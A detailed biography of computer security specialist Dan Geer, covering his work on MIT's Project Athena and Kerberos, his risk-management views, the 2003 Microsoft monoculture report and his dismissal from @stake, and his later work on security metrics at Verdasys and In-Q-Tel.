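# Dan Geer: a professional biography, from MIT's Project Athena to In-Q-Tel

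## Education, medical computing and Project Athena

Daniel E. Geer Jr., who publishes as Dan Geer, is an American specialist in computer security and risk. He is a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies, and was for years its chief information security officer (CISO). In 2003 he lost his post as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake over a report on Microsoft's dominance. Geer tended to publish on whatever he was dealing with at the time, so his subjects changed with his jobs. He first ran computers for medical researchers and then for a university campus, where much of the problem was authentication, which means proving the identity of a user or machine to a computer system. He took up risk, measurement and dependence later, after moving into finance and the security industry.

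### Engineering and biostatistics

Geer holds a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT and a doctorate in biostatistics, the statistics of medicine and public health, from the Harvard School of Public Health. ACSAC's *Invited Essayist* (2002), a speaker's note from a computer security conference, and SoS-VO's *SoS Paper Competition Review Team* both list these degrees without years.

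Geer spent ten years in clinical and research medical computing and then five at MIT's Project Athena, according to the biographical note with his conference talk *T.S. Kuhn Revisited* (Geer, 2015). Mail from Athena shows that he was working there by June 1986 and was still there in June 1989, so the medical decade probably ran from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. According to ACSAC, his last job of that decade was systems manager at Harvard's Health Sciences Computing Facility. Thieme (2015), in *Interview with Dr. Dan Geer*, describes him as a former professor at the Harvard School of Public Health, a post that ACSAC does not mention.

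In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, an interview from shortly after the 2024 US presidential election, Geer advised newcomers to have more than one specialty because the interaction between specialties is useful. He said that "some characteristics between engineering and analysis" had helped him. He did not say which ones, but he drew on both trainings elsewhere in the interview. He recalled a rule of thumb from his undergraduate days that 40% of a program should be code for handling errors, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood the lecturer. When discussing how to test new software before everyone comes to rely on it, he brought up the clinical trial, with its control group, double blinding and rules for stopping early. Asked how such a trial would work for software, he said that maybe he should write something.

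### A campus of shared workstations

MIT launched Project Athena in 1983 with the computer makers IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) as partners. Arfman and Roden, in *Project Athena*, trace the project to an early-1980s MIT study, which found that undergraduates made very little educational use of computers compared with graduate students and researchers. The idea began in the School of Engineering, with DEC as the only partner. MIT soon widened it to the whole undergraduate curriculum and looked for more sponsors.

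The designers wanted a system that could grow to 10,000 workstations of different makes and give students the same files and programs at any of them. They knew that nobody sold such a system. Making the public workstation work took almost five years, so the project, planned for five years, ran for eight, until June 1991. By then more than 95% of undergraduates used Athena regularly.

Athena's public workstations posed a security problem. On an older time-sharing computer, where many people work on one machine through terminals, the operating system checks each password and keeps the users apart. An Athena workstation could not do this, because whoever sat at it controlled it. Users could restart the machine or load their own operating system from tape, and Athena printed the root password, which gives complete control of a machine, in its documentation. A server elsewhere on the network therefore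 could not rely on a workstation to identify its user.

Mark Colan, a programmer on the project, described the security hole in a message to Geer and two others on 3 June 1986, which survives in an archive at DataMuseum.dk. Colan had set up two machines, "menelaus" and "goanna", to trust each other, so that a login from one to the other needed no password. If goanna went down, anyone could rename another workstation "goanna", create an account on it with Colan's username, "mtc", and log in to menelaus without a password. The alternative was to turn off the trust and type a password for every remote session.

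Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988), in *Kerberos*, describe three ways a network can guard against impostors. It can rely on each machine to keep them out, require each machine to prove its own identity and then trust its identification of the user, or require the user to prove his or her identity to every service. The first two make sense only where the organisation controls the machines, which left Athena with the third. Servers also had to prove their identity to users, since an impostor could pose as a server.

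*Kerberos Authentication and Authorization System* (Miller, Neuman and colleagues, 1987), part of Project Athena's technical plan, describes the Athena environment as unsuitable for bank transactions, classified data or student grades. The designers were worried about people using resources without permission, damaging other people's work and browsing through private files.

### How Kerberos works

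Kerberos is a trusted third party, a server that two parties trust to confirm each other's identity. Its designers based it on a protocol published by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, adding timestamps. Every user and service shares a secret key with Kerberos, and a user's key is computed from their password by a one-way function. The scheme uses two kinds of encrypted message. A *ticket* contains the user's name, the name of one server, the workstation's network address, the time of issue, a lifetime and a random "session key", all encrypted with that server's key. An *authenticator* contains the user's name, the workstation's address and the current time, encrypted with the session key.

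Take a student who sits down to read mail:

1. The student types a username. The workstation sends it to the Kerberos authentication server, without a password. The server makes up a session key, builds a ticket for a second Kerberos service (the ticket-granting service), and sends both back encrypted in the student's key.
2. The workstation asks for the password, computes the key from it, opens the reply and erases the password from memory. The password has not crossed the network, and an impostor who doesn't know it cannot open the reply.
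3. The mail program needs a ticket for the mail server. The workstation sends the ticket-granting service its first ticket, a fresh authenticator and the name of the mail server. Back come a ticket for the mail server and a new session key, encrypted in the old session key, so the student need not type the password again.
4. The workstation sends the mail server the new ticket with another authenticator. The mail server opens the ticket with its own key, finds the session key inside, opens the authenticator with that, and compares names, addresses and times. If everything matches, the student gets the mail.
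5. If the workstation wants proof in return, the mail server adds one to the timestamp from the authenticator and sends it back encrypted in the session key. Only a server that could open the ticket can do this.

The authenticator is needed because a thief could copy a ticket as it crosses the network. A copied ticket is useless without the session key. The thief could also copy the authenticator and resend both, so the authenticator includes the time. The server rejects a request whose timestamp is too far from its own clock, and can discard duplicates. This requires all the machines' clocks to agree to within a few minutes.

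Some security weaknesses remained. Someone could alter the login program on a public workstation to save passwords, and Athena could only make such tampering difficult. Steiner and colleagues suggested a smartcard that would do the encryption itself, so that the user's key would never enter a machine the user could not trust.

The effect of a Kerberos server failure depended on which machine failed. A single master machine held the definitive database of keys and sent a full copy to the other Kerberos machines every hour. If the master was down, people could still log in and get tickets through the copies, but nobody could change a password and administrators could not add users. Steiner and colleagues reported that this had caused no trouble because such requests were rare. If a workstation could not reach any Kerberos server, its user could not get a first ticket or a ticket for any new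 service. Tickets already issued kept working until they expired (after eight hours, for the first one), because each service checked them with its own key.

In 1986, the number of Kerberos servers to run was still undecided. One proposal was to put a server in every cluster of workstations. Steve Miller, one of the designers, estimated in a message in the DataMuseum.dk archive that three or four could handle 2,000 workstations. He wanted to spend the rest of the money on a second network gateway for each cluster, which would keep every service reachable, including Kerberos.

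### Who made Kerberos and X

Speaker biographies often give Geer much of the credit for Kerberos and for Athena's other famous product, the X Window System, which draws windows on a workstation's screen for programs that may be running on another machine. RSA Conference's *Dan Geer* calls him a "key contributor" to both. Lawfare's *Dan Geer* lists both as milestones of his career, under the year 1988. Digital Guardian more carefully says that his staff pioneered the two systems while he ran Athena's development arm.

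The papers from the time fit the careful version. On 17 December 1987 Jennifer Steiner, who was updating the Kerberos documentation, sent the project's mailing list a draft of the credits. The message, Steiner (1987), *updating credits*, lists Steven Miller, Cliff Neuman, Jeff Schiller and Jerry Saltzer as the designers. It lists Geer as one of six "contributors of ideas", not as an implementer. Steiner mentioned having missed most of Kerberos's history and asked for corrections. None appeared on the list in the following two months, though people may have replied privately.

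In the published paper, dated March 1988, Steiner and colleagues credit the design more narrowly, to Miller and Neuman, "with suggestions from" Schiller and Saltzer. They drop the draft's categories and list Geer alphabetically among 22 people who had since been involved with the project. They also thank him for comments on drafts of the paper. There is good contemporary evidence that Geer contributed ideas to Kerberos, but it is not known which ones, and he did not design it.

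There is less evidence of Geer's role in X. Robert Scheifler, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and Jim Gettys, a DEC engineer at Athena, designed X and described it in a 1986 paper. RSA Conference does not specify any part of X that Geer worked on, and the biographies support only the claim that he was responsible for people who worked on it.

According to ACSAC, Geer managed systems development for Athena. Faces of Open Source's *Dan Geer* describes him as head of system programming, which is much the same job. The phrase "running MIT's Project Athena", in the note to Geer's 2015 talk, is too broad, because MIT CSAIL lists Saltzer as the project's technical director from 1984 to 1988.

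Geer's message *notes from today's discussion of kerberos deployment* (1986) illustrates the daily work. In it, he summarised a meeting of 11 August 1986 in six points. New server programs that depended on Kerberos were to go out to all Athena machines that day, and Geer undertook to notify the people concerned. A new password-changing program would follow the next week, on staff machines on Monday and everywhere else on Friday if nothing went wrong. The old program would stay in place for use when a machine was running in single-user mode. A prototype of Kerberos went into production that September, and from January 1987 it was Athena's only means of authentication. By the time of the 1988 paper, it covered 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers.

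### Papers from Athena, and one from afterwards

Geer's early publications are mostly about running a very large number of machines with few people. The first entry in the online bibliography *Dan Geer* is *The Athena Service Management System*, a paper for the January 1988 conference of USENIX, an association of people who build and run computer systems. Athena later called this system Moira. Arfman and Roden explain that a site with more than about 200 workstations needs an economical way to install and update software. Moira kept the authoritative facts about users, machines, services and mailing lists in one central database. It used them to produce the configuration files that each service needed, which it sent to the servers on a regular schedule. *Service Management System*, the corresponding part of the technical plan by Levine, Gretzinger and colleagues, describes the same combination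 of central data and automatic distribution. Moira worked alongside Kerberos. When a new student signed up, the registration program checked the student's name and MIT number against Moira, then checked with Kerberos that nobody else had the username.

A 1989 paper covered Athena's online consulting service, through which users sent questions to human consultants. By Arfman and Roden's figures, the consultants came to answer more than 3,000 questions a month, 95% of them in under five minutes. In June 1989, Geer was due to lead an informal session at a USENIX conference in Baltimore with Win Treese, a former Athena colleague who had moved to DEC. The announcement (Treese, 1989, *BOF*) lists security among its topics, along with software distribution, network management and user accounts. *Project Athena as a distributed computer system* (Champine, Geer and Ruh, 1990) gave an overview of the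 whole design, set out the system's requirements and reviewed other ways of building a distributed system.

After leaving MIT, Geer returned to Kerberos to work on its need for synchronised clocks. A Kerberos server rejects an authenticator with the wrong time on it, so a user whose workstation clock has drifted cannot log in, even with the right password. In *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift*, Davis and Geer (1995) called this need an important limitation of the system, with political as well as technical drawbacks. It also makes it hard to set a clock securely when a machine starts up, because the machine needs the right time before it can authenticate the server that supplies it. They found that Kerberos can relax the requirement with one minor change, consistent with the existing protocol.

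A workstation, at least, could cope with a bad clock. The encrypted reply at login already includes the Kerberos server's time, so the workstation can calculate its clock's error and correct for it in later authenticators. Saltzer had suggested something similar on the mailing list in December 1987, proposing that Kerberos could send each client the difference between the two clocks. Miller had no objection, provided the figure was encrypted, but wondered whether it was worth the overhead of encrypting it.

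By the mid-1990s the case for a fix was stronger. In *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift*, the longer version published in 1996, Davis, Geer and Ts'o emphasized machines that connect to a network only occasionally, which were becoming common with mobile computing.

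## Security as risk management and the 2003 report on Microsoft

Geer left MIT in 1990 and spent most of the next thirteen years at companies that sold security, often to banks. The fullest list of his posts is a CV in *Nomination of Daniel E. Geer, Jr*, a file from a Federal Trade Commission advisory committee on online access and security. According to the CV, he worked in medical computing from 1972 to 1985, thirteen years rather than the ten in his later biography, and finished his doctorate in 1988, while he was at Athena.

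| Years | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Digital Equipment Corporation | Technical director of a resource centre in its external research program |
| 1991–1993 | Geer Zolot & Associates | Founder and president |
| 1993–1995 | OpenVision Technologies | General manager for security, then chief scientist and vice president |
| 1995–1997 | Open Market | Director of engineering |
| 1997–1999 | CertCo | Vice president and senior strategist |
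| 1999 | SystemExperts | Chief technologist |
| 2000–2003 | @stake | Chief technology officer |

Geer Zolot sold security consulting to financial firms until OpenVision bought it in 1993. Geer's Lawfare biography (*Dan Geer*) and the note with his 2015 talk both credit him with founding the first information security consulting firm on Wall Street, in 1992, but neither gives evidence that it was the first. According to his CV, he founded the firm in 1991 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so "on Wall Street" presumably describes its clients.

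CertCo dealt in digital certificates, which are signed electronic statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person or company. Geer oversaw strategy at @stake, according to ACSAC. @stake had hired a well-known group of hackers, L0pht Heavy Industries, to keep finding flaws in software from Microsoft and others. O'Brien writes in *US intelligence chiefs turn to Net pioneers* that Microsoft protested at first and later worked with @stake to formalise the process.

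### "Risk Management is Where the Money Is"

On 3 November 1998 Geer, then at CertCo, gave a talk to the Digital Commerce Society of Boston titled *Risk Management is Where the Money Is* (Geer, 1998). Security companies at the time sold what he called trust management: passwords, smartcards, fingerprint readers, certificates and anything else that helps one party decide whether to believe another. Geer argued that they were wrong to focus on trust and that the important thing was to manage risk, which means deciding which losses to prevent, which to accept and which to pay somebody else to bear.

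Geer argued against trying to prevent every breach, using the rule of thumb that halving the probability of a loss at least doubles the cost of countermeasures. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on countermeasures and has an 8% chance of a breach. Reducing that chance to 1% takes three halvings, which would bring the cost to at least $8 million a year, and no budget would reduce it to zero. At some point the next halving costs more than the loss it would avoid. Geer gave no data for the rule, but his conclusion holds as long as each further reduction costs more than the last.

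Banks already worked this way. By Geer's account, the largest ones did not really verify signatures on cheques below a secret threshold, generally above $20,000, because checking cost more than the fraud it would catch. He also did not think payment technology would push banks out of electronic commerce, because software cannot absorb a loss as a bank can. A bank's capital guarantees the whole transaction, whereas cryptography can guarantee only the signature.

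Geer expected insurers to take over much of the work of certificates. Someone who receives a certificate has to check it, the authority that issued it, whoever vouches for that authority, and so on. Most people cannot do this, so they would pay an insurer to guarantee the transaction, and the insurer would need to know the odds of a loss. He told a story, which he thought probably apocryphal, of an investment firm that wanted to insure a web venture but could not estimate the size or likelihood of a loss. The insurer asked what the firm was worth and named that figure as the premium.

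Geer had a commercial interest and opened the talk by admitting his biases. Ten days earlier, eight major banks and CertCo had formed a network built on a common risk management framework. He also wrongly predicted that the market for moving trust around would be dead or dying within two years. The talk still reached a wider audience. ACSAC mentions a reprint as a special issue of the RISKS Digest and a comment in *Wired*. The claim in the biography *Dan Geer* that the talk "changed the focus of security" is hard to test. Five years later, in *Risk management is still where the money is*, Geer (2003) was still urging people to give up on perfection and choose their trade-offs.

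Insurance works best when losses are roughly independent, so that many customers pay premiums and few claim at once. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can hit many computers on the same day. While at @stake, Geer told O'Brien that he worried about "cascade events", in which small disasters set off others. He traced this worry to his training in biostatistics and the spread of epidemics. He also took the idea of herd immunity from epidemiology. If enough of a population resists an infection, it stops spreading even though some members remain vulnerable.

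### The argument of *CyberInsecurity*

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) based a case against Microsoft on that worry. Geer was the principal author. The other six were Charles Pfleeger, Bruce Schneier, John Quarterman, Perry Metzger, Rebecca Bace and Peter Gutmann, all security or network specialists. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group, published the report on 24 September 2003.

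"CyberInsecurity" starts from society's reliance on networked computers for power, food distribution, air traffic control, banking and much else. Attackers use computers too, often ones they have hijacked, so their power grows with the network. The paper puts that growth at a factor of 2.7 a year, "or doubles every 10 months", but these figures do not agree. Doubling every ten months is a factor of about 2.3 a year, and a factor of 2.7 means doubling in a little over eight months. The paper assumes 50% more computers each year and a doubling of computing power per dollar every eighteen months, which multiply to about 2.4 a year. It also assumes that people replace a computer every four years, but this doesn't change the rate once the mix of old and new machines has settled. So ten months is about right and 2.7 is too high.

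A second calculation has a worse error. It takes the value of a network to be proportional to 2 to the power N, where N is the number of users, and concludes that 50% more users would multiply the value by 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8. The correct multiplier is 2 to the power N/2, which is absurdly large for any real network. The rest of the argument requires only that attackers' resources were growing quickly.

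The report's next premise is that identical machines share flaws. It uses the term "monoculture" for a population of computers so alike that one flaw exposes nearly all of them. It cites the research firm IDC for Windows having 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com for a market share above 97%. A worm that can infect one machine in a monoculture can infect nearly any other. The result is a cascade failure, which spreads from machine to machine, and the report gives the Nimda and Slammer worms as examples. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer used six months before the worm struck.

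Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack threatened a whole society. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, which a government can identify and guard. The other is a cascade, which spreads from machine to machine. The usual remedy for failures is redundancy, or keeping spare copies, so that if one server's disk dies, a second server takes over. This protects against random faults but not against cascades, because a worm that gets into one server can get into the other if both run the same flawed software. Limiting a cascade takes diversity, as when a farmer plants more than one crop.

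The report blames lock-in for customers' failure to diversify on their own. Microsoft tied its applications to Windows through complex, undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so competitors could not build replacements. Anyone who had to exchange files with Office users needed Office, and therefore usually Windows. Geer and his coauthors feared that security features would increase lock-in, for example through a "trusted" version of Outlook that would talk only to Microsoft's own mail server. If lock-in keeps the monoculture in place, competition policy also affects security.

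"CyberInsecurity" also argued that the tight integration made Windows more complex and so more prone to flaws. It assumed that complexity rises with the square of the amount of code, and it put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competitors'. It inferred that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws by extrapolating from this rule of thumb, not by counting flaws.

The remedies were mostly for governments to impose:

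- No operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.
- Microsoft should publish the interfaces of Windows and Office, and work with other vendors on future ones.
- Microsoft should not release Office for Windows until equivalent Linux and Mac versions were ready, or else should document protocols so that others could build alternatives.
- Users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue.

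The authors rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies and the same monoculture.

### What diversity buys

This illustration uses invented numbers. An organisation has 100 machines, spread equally over one or more platforms. Each platform has an independent 10% chance of being hit in a year, and a hit disables every machine on it.

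| Platforms | Chance of losing all 100 | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing any | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 machines |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% | 10 machines |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% | 34% | 10 machines |

Diversity does not change the average loss. It makes total loss very unlikely and some loss much more common, which is better for anyone who can survive a partial failure but not a complete one. The 50% cap corresponds to the two-platform row. It cuts the chance of total loss tenfold but nearly doubles the chance of losing half the machines, so the report's claim that a cap "would moot monoculture risk" is too strong.

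Most critics objected to the cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a pair of short articles, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground every plane of one type. Geer argued that monocultures also have a growing hidden cost, the labour of the administrators who keep them running. The Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines' operations in 2003, and the airline's head of information security, Andre Gold, told eWeek in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that the company had considered diversifying. The decision "came down to economics", because each platform would need its own specialists.

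Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later gave more weight to the cost of diversity. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. In the illustration, suppose that spreading the same staff over four platforms raises each one's risk from 10% to 15%. The expected loss rises to 15 machines and the chance of losing something to 48%, but the chance of losing everything is still only 0.05%. Cost is therefore a good argument against diversity for an ordinary business, but a weaker one for an emergency service.

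The very small probabilities in the table assume that the platforms fail independently, but real platforms share a good deal. Schneier noted that every computer on the internet has to use common protocols and file formats. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw in something that all four platforms share, the chance of losing all four is at least 1%, a hundred times the figure in the table. Schneier also thought the report overstated how uniform the Windows monoculture was. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, patches and settings.

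Trust between machines can reverse the result. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman of Cornell University ran a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktops. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that diversity helps an attacker when machines inside a network trust one another, because breaking into the weakest one gives access to the rest. If the 100 machines trust one another completely, the 34% chance of losing at least one becomes a 34% chance of losing them all. A monoculture also guards better against configuration mistakes, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everybody. The workshop participants believed that such mistakes were the main weakness at the time, but had no data to confirm it.

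Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer at a USENIX conference in 2004. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reported that Charney attacked the idea of "forced diversity", using the Slammer worm as a counterexample. Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic slowed the whole network. By that reasoning, protection would require millions of operating systems rather than two. This is a fair point about congestion, which harms machines that the worm never infects, but it doesn't address the risk to an organisation whose own machines are all infected.

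The 50% cap had practical problems too. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* asked whether an agency would have to install second-best software once the best had reached its quota. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, noted that Geer and his co-authors found the growth in risk mainly among unsophisticated users but proposed nothing to diversify home computers. The cap would not have covered those users, though opening up Office might have helped them indirectly by making it easier to leave Windows.

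### The dismissal from @stake

On Thursday 25 September, the day after the launch, @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. Accounts of when he left conflict. The company said his last day was Tuesday, but on Wednesday he joined a conference call with reporters and identified himself as working for @stake, adding that the opinions in the report were his own. He told Fitzgerald (2003), in *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing*, that he learned on Wednesday that he no longer had a job. The Associated Press story in HeraldNet, *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003), reported that he learned on Thursday, and cited an unnamed person who described a call from @stake executives that morning. The most likely explanation came from sources for Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), who said that @stake fired him on Thursday and backdated the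 firing to Tuesday to distance itself further from the report.

Accounts also conflict over when @stake learned of the report. Its officials told Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, that they had not known about it until it came out on Wednesday. But a Microsoft spokesman told Fitzgerald that @stake had been in touch late on Tuesday night to express its disappointment in the report.

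@stake's public reasons were that it had not sanctioned the report and did not share its "values and opinions". An anonymous official told Computerworld that it was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients", and that a corporate officer should have known Microsoft was a client. @stake had examined Microsoft's software for security problems, and Computerworld put Microsoft's share of @stake's income at "a hefty percentage". Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, accepted that diversity is part of a good defence but objected to how the paper framed it. Geer later admitted to Messmer (2003), in *Oh Dan Geer, where art thou?*, that he had not exactly briefed his employer on what he was going to say.

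Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in the decision, and no evidence has emerged that Microsoft asked for the firing. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that Microsoft's role would be "forever impossible to ascertain", and that a company so powerful might not need to ask. He had asked nine academics to sign the report, and said that all of them had found it "too hot for their position". One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said instead that he was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft and did not think it was the best time to add his name. He still called for "a huge outcry" over the firing. Schneier, who sat on @stake's advisory board, accused the company of putting "its private agenda ahead of intellectual integrity".

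CCIA's role as publisher made the report easy to dismiss as lobbying, although it had no bearing on whether redundancy stops a cascade. The group's members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, which competed with Microsoft, and it had supported antitrust investigations of the company in the US and Europe. Geer said that nobody had paid for the work. According to Barr's *Potatoes, Cotton, and Cyber Insecurity*, he took responsibility for the idea at the launch and said that he had approached CCIA. CCIA's introduction likewise describes the report's conclusions as independent, but it also calls the group "a catalyst and a publisher" and accuses Microsoft of illegally shutting out competitors. Americans for Technology Leadership, which had Microsoft as a founding member, made one of the loudest attacks on the report, calling it a campaign to enrich a few large companies.

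### Vista and the claim of vindication

In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would include address space layout randomisation. Many attacks at the time overran a program's memory and then jumped to code at a known location. Randomisation changes where important parts of the program sit in memory, so an attack written for one machine will probably jump to the wrong place on another. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He said that in under three years the idea had gone from something that could get you fired to a US government research priority and a Microsoft product plan.

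Microsoft was now deliberately making its machines differ, so a thousand copies of Vista behaved more like a thousand platforms than one against an attack that needed a fixed memory address. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, judged a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity to be a very sensible defence. That supports half of what Geer and his colleagues had argued, but it undercuts their main remedy because it suggests that an organisation can get useful diversity without a second vendor.

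However, Schneider's workshop report describes the protection as only probabilistic, and at that time it covered Vista itself but not the applications running on it. A failed attack also tends to crash the program, which stops the intruder and probably slows a worm, but the service still goes down, and *CyberInsecurity* was largely about keeping essential services running. Randomisation also does not help against a stolen password, a bad configuration or a faulty update, such as the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

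Lock-in also persisted. Windows still had 97% of the desktop market in 2006, according to eWeek, and the Department of Homeland Security still mainly used Windows.

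## Verdasys, In-Q-Tel and the work on measuring security

Geer was out of work for only a few months after @stake dismissed him. By February 2004 he was chief scientist of Verdasys, a Massachusetts company about a year old. *Fired Security Researcher Resurfaces* (Ward, 2004) describes its product, Digital Guardian, as a system that monitors computer users, warns them when they break an administrator's rules and eventually blocks them. The company later renamed itself Digital Guardian.

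### Protecting data instead of the network's edge

Most companies then defended the perimeter of their network with firewalls, which filter traffic to and from the outside world. Geer thought this was becoming a poor use of money. In 2004 slides published by USENIX, he noted that more and more programs sent their traffic over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Firewalls have to let web traffic through, so attackers could use the same opening. Companies were also exchanging more data with suppliers and customers, which made it harder to say who was inside the perimeter. Geer wanted to protect each file at the point where somebody used it.

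In a company white paper, *Security of Information When Economics Matters*, Geer (2004) made the economic case using cost-effectiveness analysis, an idea from health care. This method measures how much a given budget can buy, whereas cost-benefit analysis requires a price for a year of life. He quoted estimates of $236 per year of life saved for sickle cell screening and treatment of newborns, and $158,000 for heart transplants. He said that the effectiveness of security measures varied just as widely, but gave no comparable figures for them.

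The paper divides the cost of security into spending to prevent failures and spending to clean up after them. Geer wrote that the total cost is lowest where the two cost curves cross, which is true only of some curves. His 1998 talk gave the right stopping point, where further prevention would cost more than the loss it avoids.

In the same paper, which was sales literature, Geer predicted that Digital Guardian, at about $100 a desktop, would eventually replace antivirus software, firewalls, intrusion detection and patch management. Companies still use all four.

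Digital Guardian put a small program on every computer to record each operation on its files, condense the log and send it to a central store. Geer (2009) wrote in a mailing-list post, *So, the security industry has given up on the principles of least*, that customers had installed it on more than a million machines. He disclosed his interest in the products in the same post. He valued it most for proving that something had not happened. A company with a complete record can show that nobody outside the finance department opened a document, whereas one with a partial record can only say that it found no sign that anyone did. The proof does not cover a photograph of the screen or a copy on a machine without the software.

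Geer preferred this kind of accountability to access control, which decides in advance who may open what. *Object-Level Security Through Accountability* (2004) summarises his reason, which was scale. A firm with 1,000 employees and a million files has a billion possible permissions to set correctly, while a log grows only with what people do. His Lawfare biography, *Dan Geer*, credits him with the first call, in 2002, for accountability to eclipse authentication. Accountability still needs authentication, though, because a log that names the wrong user is worse than no log.

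His 2008 book, *Economics and Strategies of Data Security*, turned this into a sequence. A company that knows nothing about how its data moves has to permit everything and watch. Once it knows something, it can block particular actions, but it can forbid whatever it has not approved only when it knows everything. Geer also argued that prevention must be the only goal for secrets, since nobody can make a leaked secret secret again. TaoSecurity's *Review of Economics and Strategies of Data Security* (2008) praised the sequence but objected that prevention always fails eventually, and that Geer's claim about secrets did not fit well with his preference for monitoring over gatekeeping.

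### Geer's posts at In-Q-Tel

News of Geer's move to In-Q-Tel came out in late May 2008. TaoSecurity still listed Verdasys as his employer that April, and Conway's *Metricon 3.0* listed him under In-Q-Tel at a workshop on 29 July.

The CIA established In-Q-Tel, which began work in 1999. Its ways of investing include equity, money for product development and intellectual property arrangements (Carlson, 2006, *Former Cyber-Security Chief to Head CIAs Venture Capital Arm*).

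Christopher Darby, a former chairman and chief executive of @stake, was In-Q-Tel's chief executive when Geer arrived. In-Q-Tel (2006) announced that Darby would start on 18 September 2006, and Cerberus' *Christopher Darby* says that he left in 2023 after 17 years. Darby may well have helped hire Geer, but the dates alone do not prove it.

Geer's public work went far beyond a CISO's usual job of protecting the employer's own information and systems. The editor's note to his *A New Cybersecurity Research Agenda (In Three Minutes or Less)* describes him as paid to help answer big questions about computer security, national security, privacy and technology. In *Toward a Culture of Security Measurement* (Krebs on Security, 2010), Brian Krebs gave Geer's title as "chief information security philosopher officer".

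Geer had become a senior fellow by late 2024, when The Cipher Brief introduced him as a consultant who had been CISO "for many, many years". Schneier on Security's *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security* (2021) still called him CISO, so the change probably came between 2021 and 2024. Many pages were never updated, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Dan Geer* and RSA Conference's *Dan Geer* both still listed him as CISO in 2026.

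### SecurityMetrics.org and MetriCon

A biostatistician judges a treatment by comparing patients who received it with patients who did not. Security had few such comparisons. A company that buys a firewall and has no known breach cannot tell whether the firewall worked, nobody attacked, or an intruder got in unnoticed.

In a column on five years of the Index of Cyber Security, Geer (2016) recalled a meeting about 25 years earlier at which a bank's CISO demanded to know how secure the bank was, whether it was better off than a year before, and whether it was spending the right amount. Geer still considered the first question unanswerable, but he thought the second was straightforward for anyone who kept careful records and stable definitions, so he concentrated on trends.

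Geer co-founded SecurityMetrics.org, which ran a discussion group for people trying to measure security. His Lawfare biography dates the founding to 2004. But in his message *MetriCon 1.0* (2006), Geer wrote that three people had started the group and that it had grown to 150 in a year, which suggests 2005. About 30 members had lunch at a conference in February 2006 and decided to hold a workshop. In his announcement on Shostack + Friends (2006), Andrew Jaquith called the workshop the first convention devoted exclusively to security metrics and credited Geer with persuading USENIX to host it.

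MetriCon 1.0 took place in Vancouver on 1 August 2006 and drew 44 people, 30 of them from industry. Geer's report *MetriCon 1.0* describes an opening debate on whether anyone could measure security at all. Jaquith wanted numbers that were consistent, cheap to gather and specific to their context, and urged people to start measuring something. Steve Bellovin of Columbia University thought measuring security was infeasible with existing software. He argued that a building code can specify how strong a wall must be, but that software is brittle. Its defences, he said, have to be perfect, and each extra layer adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's work.

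Other speakers suggested indirect measures. Bob Blakley of the Burton Group compared them to blood pressure and temperature, which may not cause an illness but usually change with it. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter had studied flaws in the original code of one version of the OpenBSD operating system. In their model, the expected number of reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start of the study to 0.024 at the end, though reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws.

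Epstein (2006), in *Review of USENIX Security*, wrote that the workshop had stimulated discussion but that it was too early to tell whether it had produced results. The meetings continued, and Geer chaired the third in 2008. By the tenth, in March 2019, the data had improved greatly. In 2006 one speaker had worked from 449 penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a client's systems. Jaquith (2019), in *Metricon X*, lists a talk based on 700,000 software assessments and more than 22 million findings. The meeting was still small, with 48 people.

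### The Index of Cyber Security

Geer had already tried two indices with Daniel Conway. The first, the Security Pressure Index, combined other people's figures on phishing, spam, data loss and newly published software flaws. They gave it up after five years because any of the sources could change without warning. The second tracked the black-market price of stolen data, until police infiltrated the forums where thieves sold it and the prices became unavailable. Geer concluded that an index would last only if its creators collected the data themselves.

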